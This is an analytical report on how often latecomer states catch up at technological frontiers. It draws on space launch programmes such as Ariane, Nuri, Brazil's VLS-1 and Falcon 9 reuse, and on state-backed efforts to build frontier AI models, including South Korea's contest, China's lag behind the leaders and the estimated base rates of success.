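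Most of the same governments tried again through ESA. This time France paid most of the cost and its space agency managed the entire project. The new rocket, Ariane, reached orbit on its first flight in December 1979. The countries and much of the technology were the same, so the comparison supports Hymans's view that management can decide whether a project works. But France had gained eight years of experience with Diamant.

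Iraq, South Africa and Argentina all worked on launchers closely related to missiles. In December 1989 Iraq tested one made of five modified Scud missiles strapped together, and it exploded about 45 seconds into the flight. The 1991 Gulf War ended the project. South Africa flew three test rockets without satellites in 1989 and 1990, with Israeli help, and cancelled the programme in 1994. Argentina scrapped its Condor missile, which was supposed to lead to a launcher, in 1993. South Africa and Argentina both acted under American pressure. Spain developed a small launcher in the 1990s but dropped it before the first test.

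### South Korea's route through Russia

South Korea began work on a satellite launcher in 2002 without a suitable large engine. The United States refused to help, so in 2004 South Korea hired a Russian company to supply the complete first stage of a rocket called Naro-1. South Korean engineers built the small second stage, but an agreement between the South Korean and Russian governments kept them from examining the first. Launches in 2009 and 2010 failed, and the third, in January 2013, succeeded. The project cost roughly 500 billion won.

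Naro-1 isn't a threshold success, since a Russian stage did most of the lifting. But the project gave South Korea a launch site and practice at joining stages and running a countdown. By then South Korea had started on Nuri, a rocket with South Korean engines in all three stages. Nuri cost about 2 trillion won between 2010 and 2022. About 250 engineers at the state institute, KARI, and some 300 companies worked on it. They spent many months redesigning the main engine to stop violent pressure waves in the combustion chamber. On the first flight, in October 2021, a helium tank broke loose and the third stage shut down 46 seconds early. The second flight reached orbit in June 2022, 20 years after the country began trying to reach orbit.

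Nuri has succeeded on four of its five flights. The fifth, on 7 October 2026, carried 15 satellites weighing about 1,071 kg in total and released 14 of them, according to The Korea Times' *Nuri rocket successfully completes 5th flight* (2026). KARI is handing the rocket over to a private company, Hanwha Aerospace. The Korea Times' *Private sector's role increased in 5th Nuri launch* (2026) reports that Hanwha's staff operated 18 of the 22 launch consoles on that flight, after mostly watching on the fourth.

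Reaching orbit has not made South Korea competitive. Workers build each Nuri rocket by hand, and the head of the country's space agency said the current process would not work for even two launches a year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea achieves satellite deployment milestone with 5th Nuri launch*. He expects Nuri to pass the 90% success rate that customers want on its 11th flight, which would require six more successes in a row. South Korea has attempted ten orbital launches, compared with about 2,750 by the United States.

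### Brazil's decades without a launch

Brazil proposed its VLS-1 rocket in 1979, well before South Korea started, and planned to launch it in 1989. It first flew in November 1997, but one of the four boosters didn't ignite, and controllers destroyed the rocket after 65 seconds. They also had to destroy the second rocket, about three minutes into its flight in December 1999.

On 22 August 2003, days before the planned third launch, one of the motors ignited while people were working on the rocket. The explosion killed 21 of them and destroyed the launch tower. Investigators thought an electrical fault had probably set off the motor, and they criticised years of poor safety management and shortages of money and staff. Brazil rebuilt the tower but never flew VLS-1 again, and it cancelled the rocket in 2016. A parallel plan to launch a Ukrainian rocket from Brazil had collapsed in 2015, also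 without a flight.

Brazil had far less money. South Korea's Nuri cost around $140 million a year on average, while the Brazilian Space Agency's whole budget in 2019 was about $45 million. Money also affects how much a programme can learn from failure. Japan and South Korea had another rocket ready within about two years after a failure, and sometimes within months. Brazil's three rockets were spread over six years, and the accident then killed many of the people who knew how to build the next one.

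South Korea and Brazil also used foreign suppliers differently. South Korea bought one large piece of hardware from one experienced supplier, used it until it succeeded, and then replaced it. Brazil tried to build nearly everything itself, bought some parts abroad, and later split its effort between VLS-1 and the Ukrainian project. South Korea was also richer and had a much stronger engineering industry, and two cases can't show how much buying first mattered compared with those advantages.

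### Missile-related export controls

A rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can usually be turned into a long-range missile, so governments restrict both. In 1987 seven Western countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal agreement on exports. Its members agreed to refuse almost all sales of rockets that could carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and of their main parts. Every useful satellite launcher exceeds that limit.

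The controls helped end the South African and Argentine programmes and slowed others. In 1991 Russia agreed to sell India an advanced upper-stage engine and the technology to make it. The United States imposed sanctions, and in 1993 Russia withdrew the technology but still supplied several finished stages. India successfully flew its own engine in 2014, about two decades later. Brazil also had trouble getting parts and services for its rocket motors in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

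Denial doesn't fully explain Brazil's failure, because South Korea faced restrictions too. Brazil joined the MTCR in 1995, before any of its launch attempts, and South Korea joined in 2001, before its deal with Russia. Membership made trade easier but didn't guarantee it, and the United States remained reluctant to help new launcher programmes in either country. South Korea also had to accept American limits on its missiles and large solid-fuel rockets until 2021. This was one reason it concentrated on liquid-fuel engines, which are less useful for missiles because they take longer to prepare.

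Latecomers that started before 1975 succeeded more often than those that started later, as was also true of nuclear weapons. Six of the seven earlier programmes reached orbit, compared with four of the nine later ones. A gap that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time. The gap also depends on three missile-like projects, in Iraq, South Africa and Argentina. Without them the later record is four in six, so the evidence that reaching orbit has become harder is weak.

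### How Falcon 9 moved the frontier

The second goal changed after 2015 because of SpaceX, a private company founded in 2002. SpaceX lost its first three small rockets and reached orbit with the fourth in September 2008. NASA was already helping to pay for the development of a larger rocket, Falcon 9, and that December it gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station. NASA later estimated that developing Falcon 9 in its traditional way would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX reported spending about $300 million.

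NASA was buying deliveries and hadn't asked for a reusable rocket. SpaceX tested its landings on flights that customers had already paid for. Boosters normally fell into the sea after use, so a failed landing cost SpaceX little. The first booster landed successfully on 22 December 2015, and a used booster flew again in March 2017.

A returning booster has to keep some fuel to slow itself down and land. Falcon 9 can lift 22.8 tonnes to low orbit if SpaceX throws the booster away, but only 17.5 tonnes, or 77% as much, if the booster lands on a ship. The booster makes up about 60% of the price of a rocket that flies once, so if the rocket costs 100 units, the booster accounts for 60. If checking and repairing the booster adds five units per flight and it flies 20 times, each launch costs 48 units: 3 for the booster, 5 for the checks and repairs, and 40 for the rest of the rocket. The cost per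 tonne then falls by 37%. If the booster flies only twice, each launch costs 75 units and the saving per tonne is 2%. A latecomer therefore needs many launches, as well as a working landing system, to save much through reuse.

SpaceX created much of that demand itself with Starlink, its satellite internet service. Falcon 9 had flown 120 times in 2026 by 11 November, including 85 flights for Starlink and 15 for American national security, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Launches Classified USSF-627 Mission From Vandenberg* (2026). Later that month SpaceX launched two Falcon 9s from the same pad 32 hours apart and recovered a booster for the 680th time on the second flight, according to The News International's *SpaceX sets 32-hour launchpad turnaround record at Vandenberg with NROL-136 mission* (2026).

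China's launch record shows how hard it is to catch up with a leader that keeps advancing. In 2015, China launched 19 times and SpaceX seven. In 2025, China launched 93 times, but SpaceX's Falcon 9 alone flew 165 times. By the end of that year, the only companies to have landed an orbital booster were SpaceX and Blue Origin, both American. Blue Origin landed its New Glenn booster on the second try, according to Universe Magazine's *Confirmation of space trends*.

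### What the followers have achieved

Europe and Japan committed to new rockets in 2014, a year before the first Falcon 9 landing. Europe's Ariane 6 and Japan's H3 were supposed to cost about half as much as the rockets they replaced, and neither reuses its boosters. Europe's planners doubted that reuse would pay with only about ten launches a year. That was a reasonable worry given the arithmetic above, but planning for so few launches also meant accepting a small share of the market.

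Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, four years late, after development that cost about €4 billion. By then Falcon 9 boosters had landed more than 300 times. Ariane 6 had flown five times by the end of 2025, and a more powerful version followed in February 2026. The rocket gives Europe its own way into orbit, but governments have agreed to subsidise it by up to €340 million a year. Japan's H3 failed on its first flight in 2023 and again in December 2025, but it launched a probe towards the moons of Mars in October 2026. Japan made only four launches in 2025. It first flew a small experimental reusable rocket in July 2026, and Europe planned to begin testing a larger one, Themis, at the end of the year.

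India launched five times in 2025. In 2024 its government approved about 82 billion rupees to develop a rocket with a reusable first stage. Skyroot, a private Indian company, reached orbit on its first attempt in July 2026 with a small rocket that isn't reusable.

China is much closer to SpaceX than the others. Two Chinese rockets reached orbit in December 2025 but failed to land their boosters. The first successful Chinese booster recovery came on 10 July 2026, when a net on a ship caught the first stage of the state-built Long March-10B. The private company LandSpace landed its Zhuque-3 booster on legs in the desert on 19 August (Xinhua, *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land*, 2026). Its investors include a state industrial fund.

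The two Chinese rockets can carry about 16 and 18 tonnes when they recover their boosters, according to Business Standard's *China's LandSpace makes history, recovers rocket booster after launch*, so they roughly match Falcon 9 in size. China's first recovery came ten and a half years after SpaceX's. If China takes as long as SpaceX did to go from first recovering a booster to reusing one, it will reuse one in about October 2027. Business Standard also reports that China's two planned satellite internet networks had only around 200 satellites each, while Starlink had more than 10,000, partly because China lacked a reusable rocket. Those networks could give Chinese companies the steady demand for launches that Europe never had.

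Launch counts suggest that the gap may be narrowing:

| Period | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 193 | 93 | About 329 |
| January to March 2026 | 47 | 18 | 72 |
| April to June 2026 | 47 | 26 | 81 |
| October 2026 | 12 | 6 | 21 |
| November 2026 | 12 | 11 | 27 |

The national figures for 2025 come from BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches*, which includes Rocket Lab's flights from New Zealand in the American total. The world total comes from Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country*, which counts launches differently and gives the United States 181. The quarterly figures come from BryceTech's *Bryce Briefing 2026 Q1* and *Bryce Briefing 2026 Q2* (both 2026). Two Russian-language monthly summaries, *Falcon 9 летает всё реже, но это самая востребованная ракета октября* and *Россия провела три космических запуска в ноябре, США — 12, Китай — 11* (both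 2026), supply the remaining figures.

November's near tie probably reflects SpaceX's plans more than China's progress. Falcon 9 launched no Starlink satellites that month, for the first time in four years (Wall, 2026, *A vision of the future*). SpaceX is developing Starship, a much larger rocket whose upper stage is also meant to be reusable. In the same month, the launch tower's arms caught a returning Starship upper stage for the first time. If Starship takes over the Starlink flights, a Chinese company that matches Falcon 9 may have caught up only with SpaceX's previous generation of rockets.

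### The success rates

For the first goal, the finance ministry's rate is ten in 16, or 63%. The negotiator leaves out South Africa, Argentina and Spain, which chose to stop, and gets ten in 13, or 77%. If American pressure left South Africa and Argentina with no real choice, both belong back in the count and the negotiator's rate falls to 67%. Argentina, Brazil and Turkey are working on new launchers. Adding these three open cases to the ministry's count gives a rate of 53% if all three fail and 68% if all three succeed.

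Only Ariane 6 and H3 are far enough along to judge against the second goal, and neither has come close to Falcon 9 on cost or launch frequency. They count as failures only by that standard, because both rockets work and their governments also wanted independent access to space. The negotiator's rate is the same because neither government stopped.

| Goal | Finished programmes that succeeded | Rule of succession | 90% interval |
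|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite on a home-built rocket | 10 of 16 (63%) | 61% | 42% to 79% |
| Parity with Falcon 9 | 0 of 2 | 25% | 2% to 63% |

Two cases provide very little evidence about the true rate, and the intervals overlap. But the difference isn't due to weaker contenders, since Europe and Japan had both reached orbit decades earlier. The states that try to reach the frontier are among the most capable of those that passed the threshold.

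Europe caught up at an older frontier. By the late 1980s, its Ariane rockets had won about half of the world's commercial satellite launches, partly because the United States had chosen to rely on the costly Space Shuttle. Europe kept a leading position for about two decades, until SpaceX undercut it. Counting this success would raise the frontier record to one in three and the rule-of-succession estimate to 40%.

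**First satellite on a home-built rocket**

| State or group | Start | Outcome | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union (first mover) | 1955 | Reached | 2 |
| United States (first mover) | 1955 | Reached | 3 |
| France | 1961 | Reached | 4 |
| Europe (ELDO) | 1962 | Failed | 11 |
| Japan | About 1964 | Reached | 6 |
| Britain | 1964 | Reached, after cancellation | 7 |
| China | 1965 | Reached | 5 |
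| Europe (ESA) | 1973 | Reached | 6 |
| India | About 1973 | Reached | 7 |
| Brazil (VLS-1) | 1979 | Failed | 37 |
| Argentina (Condor) | Early 1980s | Stopped by choice | About 10 |
| Israel | About 1982 | Reached | 6 |
| South Africa | Late 1980s | Stopped by choice | About 6 |
| Iraq | About 1988 | Ended by others' action | 3 |
| Spain | Early 1990s | Stopped by choice | About 9 |
| North Korea | By 1998 | Reached | At least 14 |
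| South Korea | 2002 | Reached | 20, or 12 for Nuri alone |
| Iran | About 2004 | Reached | 5 |

**Parity with Falcon 9**

| State or group | Start | Outcome at the frontier | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe (Ariane 6) | 2014 | Failed | 10 to first flight |
| Japan (H3) | 2014 | Failed | 9 to first flight |
| China (state and private rockets) | About 2015 | Open | 11 by 2026 |
| India (reusable launcher) | 2024 | Open | 2 by 2026 |

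## State-backed attempts to build frontier AI models

No government programme has yet produced an AI model that matches the best American ones. South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the European Union and several other governments have backed general-purpose models since 2023, but most wanted a competent national model rather than the world's best. Chinese companies come closest to the leaders, trailing by roughly three to nine months depending on the measure. All of these efforts are still running, so it is too early to calculate a base rate from them.

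The models covered here are large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and code using thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs). Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run or adapt it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models instead.

That leaves other countries dependent on American companies and the American government. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, note that the US government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models and that two of OpenAI's faced similar delays. They think both companies may eventually stop giving software developers access to their most capable models. A government worried about losing access may want its own model even if it is much worse than the American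 ones.

### Seven national programmes

| Programme | Start | Goal | Public money | Computing power | Notable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2023 | Leading open models | No full figure published | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 GPUs for the largest Falcon | Falcon 180B, K2 |
| Russia (Sberbank) | 2023 | Independent Russian models | No separate figure published | Not published | GigaChat Ultra |
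| Switzerland | 2023 | A fully open, lawful model | About 20 million francs, plus supercomputer time | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips | Apertus 70B |
| India | 2024 | Models for Indian languages and needs | 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) for the whole AI mission | About 38,000 GPUs, shared by many users | Sarvam 105B |
| Japan | 2024 | Strong domestic models | About 1 trillion yen planned over five years | Shared among many companies | PLaMo |
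| European Union | 2024 | Open models in all official languages | €37 million for the main project | Public supercomputers | EuroLLM |
| South Korea | 2025 | 95% of the leaders' performance | Mostly free use of GPUs | About 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs per team | Motif 3 |

The UAE was closest to the leaders at the start. In September 2023 its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open models. The institute rated it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was already six months old. Later Falcon models were much smaller. In 2025 a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on one from China's Alibaba. The university later trained a larger K2 model from scratch.

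India, Switzerland and the EU never set out to match the leaders. India's government chose start-ups such as Sarvam to build models that work well in Indian languages, and it spends much of its AI budget on computing power for other users. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus and published its training data and methods as well as its weights. The EU's main project, OpenEuroLLM, shares €37 million among about 20 organisations. The EU also wants to raise €20 billion for up to five data centres, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, but someone would still have to train a leading model in them.

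Japan first paid for computing time for many companies, then in late 2025 planned a larger effort around a new company involving SoftBank. Russia's Sberbank, which is just over half state-owned, published a version of GigaChat with 702 billion weights in 2025. Sanctions make it hard for Russian companies to buy the chips they would need to go much further.

The best available comparison uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines the results of several tests into one score. In August 2026 only American, Chinese and South Korean models scored above 40, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. The top score was 63, so any model Artificial Analysis had tested from the other six programmes was at least 23 points behind.

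### South Korea's contest

South Korea launched its national AI model project in June 2025 as a knockout competition. The government gave five teams access to state-owned GPUs and planned to eliminate teams until two were left. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) gives the target as at least 95% of the leading models' performance.

In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, an early favourite, because the company had adapted foreign models instead of training its own from scratch, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*. The ministry also dropped a second team and later admitted a start-up, Motif, which it eliminated in August. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif's new model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis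 index, compared with 37 for Upstage's, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's.

The scoring system made it possible to eliminate the team closest to the frontier. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, counted for 40 points out of 100, and the best and worst teams were only four points apart on them, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). Experts and users awarded the other 60 points, and the ministry said Motif was weaker on practical use. Those rules are much better suited to choosing a useful national model than to reaching the frontier.

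On the same index, a model needed about 60 points in August to reach 95% of the top score. Motif reached 75% and Upstage, the best of the surviving teams, reached 59%. Officials said the gap between the best Korean model and the world's best had narrowed from 19 points to 16 since the first evaluation. Without Motif, however, the gap was 26 points.

In August the vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, praised the narrowing gap. In early October he said the gap had widened since Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. He was explaining why South Korea needed a second, much larger programme.

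#### The larger programme planned for 2027

South Korea's government wants to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a new frontier AI programme. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and the rest for training data (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government would concentrate the money on a lead developer instead of spreading it among rivals, and take shares in return. Development is expected to begin in March 2027 (The Standard, *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*).

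*배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports total funding of 16 trillion won, or about $12 billion, including 11 trillion from private investors. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that he had first considered giving the work to the two winners of the existing contest. He switched to an open call because giving each winner ten times as many GPUs could have looked like favouritism. The final amount may differ from the proposal, because parliament cut some of the government's plans and added to others before passing the 2027 budget on 2 December (Segye Ilbo, *825조 규모 내년도 예산안, 국회 본회의 통과…역대 최대 순증*).

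South Korean officials disagree about what the money is for. The president told parliament that the goal was top global performance, according to 박, in *李대통령 "미래 성장동력에 과감히 투자…R&D에 39조5000억원*. But Ryu said in an interview that aiming for parity with America's richest companies would be unrealistic, and set the level of China's best models as the target (안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). If China's best models are still behind the frontier when South Korea matches them, the programme could meet Ryu's target without reaching the frontier.

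Anyone can already download the leading Chinese open models, so the main benefit of a state-backed model would be independence. Kan and colleagues point out that the Chinese developer Moonshot requires companies that earn more than $20 million a year from selling access to models to negotiate a separate agreement before offering its Kimi K3. Chinese companies could also stop publishing weights. Whether independence is worth $3.5 billion of public money depends on how likely the government thinks it is to lose access to foreign models.

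### How much the Chinese state did

China's government set a goal in 2017 for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its most direct attempt at a leading language model was Wu Dao 2.0, which a state-backed institute in Beijing announced in 2021. The model had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3 but never became a widely used product.

Private companies built the Chinese models that now compete with American ones. The hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek. Alibaba, a listed company, promised in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on computing and AI over three years, more than six times the 60 billion yuan in the national AI investment fund set up that year. Moonshot, founded in 2023, raised money from Alibaba and other technology companies.

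Of the four companies, Zhipu (Z.ai) has the closest ties to the state. It grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and funds owned by several Chinese cities hold shares in it. All four benefited from public universities, and some from subsidised computing. But the Chinese state mostly supported developers that chose their own projects, while South Korea's ministry picks the teams and writes the test. China's record is therefore better evidence of what a large private industry can do with state support than of what a state-run programme can do.

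### Measuring China's lag

Researchers usually measure a lag by finding when a leading model first reached the follower's score. Epoch AI, an American research institute, does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch's index for cybersecurity alone. The UK AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models on cyber tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, according to Inc. Russia. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a brief Japanese summary, describes engineer Sebastian Raschka's tracker of open models.

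| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Two Chinese models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
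| Raschka's tracker | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |

Epoch's two figures are compatible. The first covers only 2026 and includes open models from any country, though Chinese companies make most of the best open models. The second is an average over several years that included a 14-month gap. The cyber results are weak evidence about other skills, and NIST tested only one company's model.

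A lag also grows every day until the follower's next release. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched a Claude model that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, and Anthropic had released a better model in the meantime. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

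Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* argues that the lag may grow to nine months because the United States has tightened its rules on renting AI chips to Chinese companies abroad. It cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases for lack of chips. It also reports that in late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. In August, the gap was three points, with Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Kimi K3 at 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

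However, Artificial Analysis changed its tests between those dates. The newer Kimi scored 13 points lower than the older one, but the model is very unlikely to be that much worse. The increase from three points to 18 therefore doesn't show how much further behind China fell. The nine-month figure is a forecast, which Tom's Hardware supports partly by treating Epoch's cyber result as a measure of general ability.

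Public release dates probably understate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. American companies sometimes use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lag to account for this, though that is the author's own estimate.

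### Why a small gap in scores can mislead

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and American models at 3%, down from 15% early in the year. The figure came from one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, according to the Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A leader that already scores 83 out of 100 can gain at most 17 more points, however much it improves, while a follower can keep rising towards the same maximum. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set should not be used to judge all models. New tests reveal differences between models again but make scores harder to compare over time, which is why Raschka uses a fixed index.

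A close score also doesn't show that a follower could have reached it alone. The follower may have started from a released model, as K2 Think did, or used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling leading American models on a large scale. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same accusation and argues that distillation and loopholes in chip controls have kept Chinese companies close. Anthropic sells competing models and lobbies for stricter controls, and several Chinese companies deny that their progress came from distillation.

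The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese companies catch up. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation shortens that lead by an estimated six and a half months or so, to roughly the gap Epoch measured. The evidence for the estimate is thin and includes experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies gain somewhat more than this from being behind, because they can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later and copy methods that others have already tested.

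These savings last only while somebody else is ahead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities that China developed itself from those it got from the United States, and argue that the present lag doesn't predict what would happen if American companies slowed down. The distinction also matters to a state that wants to take the lead, because methods that keep it six months behind at low cost may not help it overtake. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

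Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year, even though commentators kept describing China as catching up. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a follower that stays seven months behind a quickly improving leader is making rapid progress without closing the gap.

### Private companies that started late

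Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, several years after the leading AI companies had started. In 2024 it built a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs in about four months, and in July 2025, just over two years after xAI was founded, its Grok 4 model briefly led the Artificial Analysis index. xAI reached first place faster than any successful state programme in the earlier sections except the first movers. But Musk could raise billions of dollars and hire researchers from Google and OpenAI, and xAI had no trouble buying American chips.

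Meta had money and experienced staff too, but it fell behind. By Raschka's measure, its Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the best closed models in July 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. Meta responded by paying $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a data company, and putting Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI group. It also offered individual researchers pay packages reportedly worth over $100 million. By September 2026, Meta had a model ahead of Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. The recovery took a little over a year and cost more than most governments could justify to taxpayers.

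Mistral, a French company founded in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, has excellent staff but less money than the leading labs. It produced competitive small models within months. In 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, mostly from ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, but it trained its largest model of that year on only about 3,000 GPUs. OhmyNews reports that all four Korean models in the August 2026 evaluation beat Europe's main models, so Mistral's best model probably scored at or below LG's 31 points, which was less than half the top score.

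South Korea's planned programme falls between Mistral and xAI in resources. Its $12 billion in public and private money is less than the $20 billion that xAI raised in a single round in January 2026. A Vera Rubin GPU is several times as powerful as an H100, but 10,000 of them would probably give South Korea no more computing power in 2027 than xAI had in 2024. South Korea could still produce a strong model, since DeepSeek got close to the leaders with far fewer chips than xAI. But parity is unlikely unless the Korean developers are much more efficient than their rivals.

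Hiring may be even harder for governments than funding. xAI and Meta recruited people who had recently built leading models, and paid whatever it took to get them. A ministry that worries about favouritism, or has to defend salaries in parliament, would find it hard to do the same. It could still help a company like Motif that already has a good team, as long as the selection rules don't eliminate the company.

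### Coding the programmes

For AI, threshold success means training a general-purpose model from scratch and releasing it for others to use. All eight programmes below have passed the threshold, if South Korea's counts Motif's model, which the ministry supported before the elimination. Five of the eight weren't really trying to match the leaders, so it would be wrong to count them as failures at the frontier.

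| State or group | Start | Threshold success | Outcome at the frontier | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2017 | Yes | Open | 9 by 2026 |
| UAE | 2023 | Yes | Open | 3 by 2026 |
| Russia | 2023 | Yes | Not attempted | – |
| Switzerland | 2023 | Yes | Not attempted | – |
| India | 2024 | Yes | Not attempted | – |
| Japan | 2024 | Yes | Not attempted | – |
| European Union | 2024 | Yes | Not attempted | – |
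| South Korea | 2025 | Yes | Open | 1 by 2026 |

All eight of the efforts counted passed the threshold, but that rate is almost no use to a state that wants the best model, because methods and open models are so widely available that a competent university can pass. The rate also leaves out efforts that never released anything.

None of the three state-backed attempts to build frontier AI models has succeeded or failed yet. With no finished cases, the rule of succession gives 50%, but that is its starting assumption and reflects no information about AI. The success rate would be 0% if the three attempts were counted as failures and 100% if they were counted as successes. It is too early to count them either way, because two are at most three years old and the third, China's, has until 2030 to meet its own deadline. For now, forecasters have to rely on rates from older technologies.

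## Which past cases frontier AI resembles, and the rates they give

A forecast for frontier AI depends heavily on which older technology's success rate it uses. Ten of 16 latecomers launched their own satellite, but none of six finished fighter programmes matched the best aircraft of its day.

Chips are probably the closest match for AI. Judging mainly by past programmes that chased a moving frontier, a great power with its own chip industry has roughly a one in four chance of catching up with the leading AI developers and keeping up. A rich middle power has about one chance in twelve, and a small or poor state has one or two in a hundred.

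### Six technologies compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Chips | Aircraft and engines | Supercomputers | Space launch | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the goal move? | No | Yes, about every two years | Yes, slowly | Yes | Not for a first satellite | Yes, within months |
| Are key inputs for sale? | Rarely | Mostly, but not the best machines to China | Yes, under licence | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly, but not the best chips to China |
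| Does knowledge leak? | The science does | Through licences and hiring | Slowly | Fairly easily | Partly | Very easily |
| Do rivals use denial or force? | Both | Denial | Denial | Denial | Mostly denial | Denial so far |
| How fast do costs rise? | No clear trend | 11% a year for a factory | With each generation | Doubled in about 20 years in Japan | No clear trend | Investment in training doubles yearly |
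| Who leads? | States | Firms | Firms | Firms build, states buy | States, then SpaceX | Firms |
| Can outsiders see success? | Yes, after a test | Yes | Sales yes, stealth no | If the owner submits a result | Yes | Only for released models |
| Latecomers that succeeded | 3 of 9 since 1970 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 18 | 3 of 7 | 10 of 16 to orbit, 0 of 2 to parity | None finished |

The frontier advances faster in AI than in any of the past cases. A two-year delay makes an AI developer miss several generations, compared with one for a chipmaker.

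Costs also rise faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. Suppose a follower's parliament approves a fixed annual budget equal to what the leader spends today. After five years, the leader will be spending 1.7 times as much as the follower if its costs rise by 11% a year, as they did for chip factories, and 32 times as much if they double every year. A budget that looks generous at first can therefore be much too small before the programme ends, although spending can't double forever and DeepSeek showed that a follower can get close with far fewer chips.

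Most governments can still buy AI chips, as China could buy Intel's processors for its supercomputers until 2015. But unlike a state that already has enough uranium for a bomb, an AI developer has to keep buying, because it needs better chips every couple of years. An embargo can therefore hurt even an established AI programme, just as American licensing of engines still holds back China's airliner.

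AI differs most from jet engines in how easily knowledge spreads. Gilli and Gilli argued that a rival can't copy skills that engineers learn only through experience. In AI, a follower can download a strong model, read how others built theirs and train on the answers of a better one. Secrecy may not stop this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project, concluded that key ideas in AI would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. But leaks only help a follower reach a level the leader has already reached.

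AI resembles chips on most of the other features. Private firms lead, a few suppliers control the essential equipment, and governments restrict its export. Supercomputers are the better comparison for a government that wants a strong model for its own use, because it can buy the processors and doesn't have to win customers. It would still have to train a new model every few months to stay in first place, whereas Japan's Earth Simulator supercomputer ranked first for more than two years unchanged.

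### The nuclear analogy

Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads Meta's AI group. They think AI is most usefully compared with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which can also cause mass destruction. They liken AI chips to uranium, because states that control the supply can limit who builds what. They also expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain dominance through AI, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

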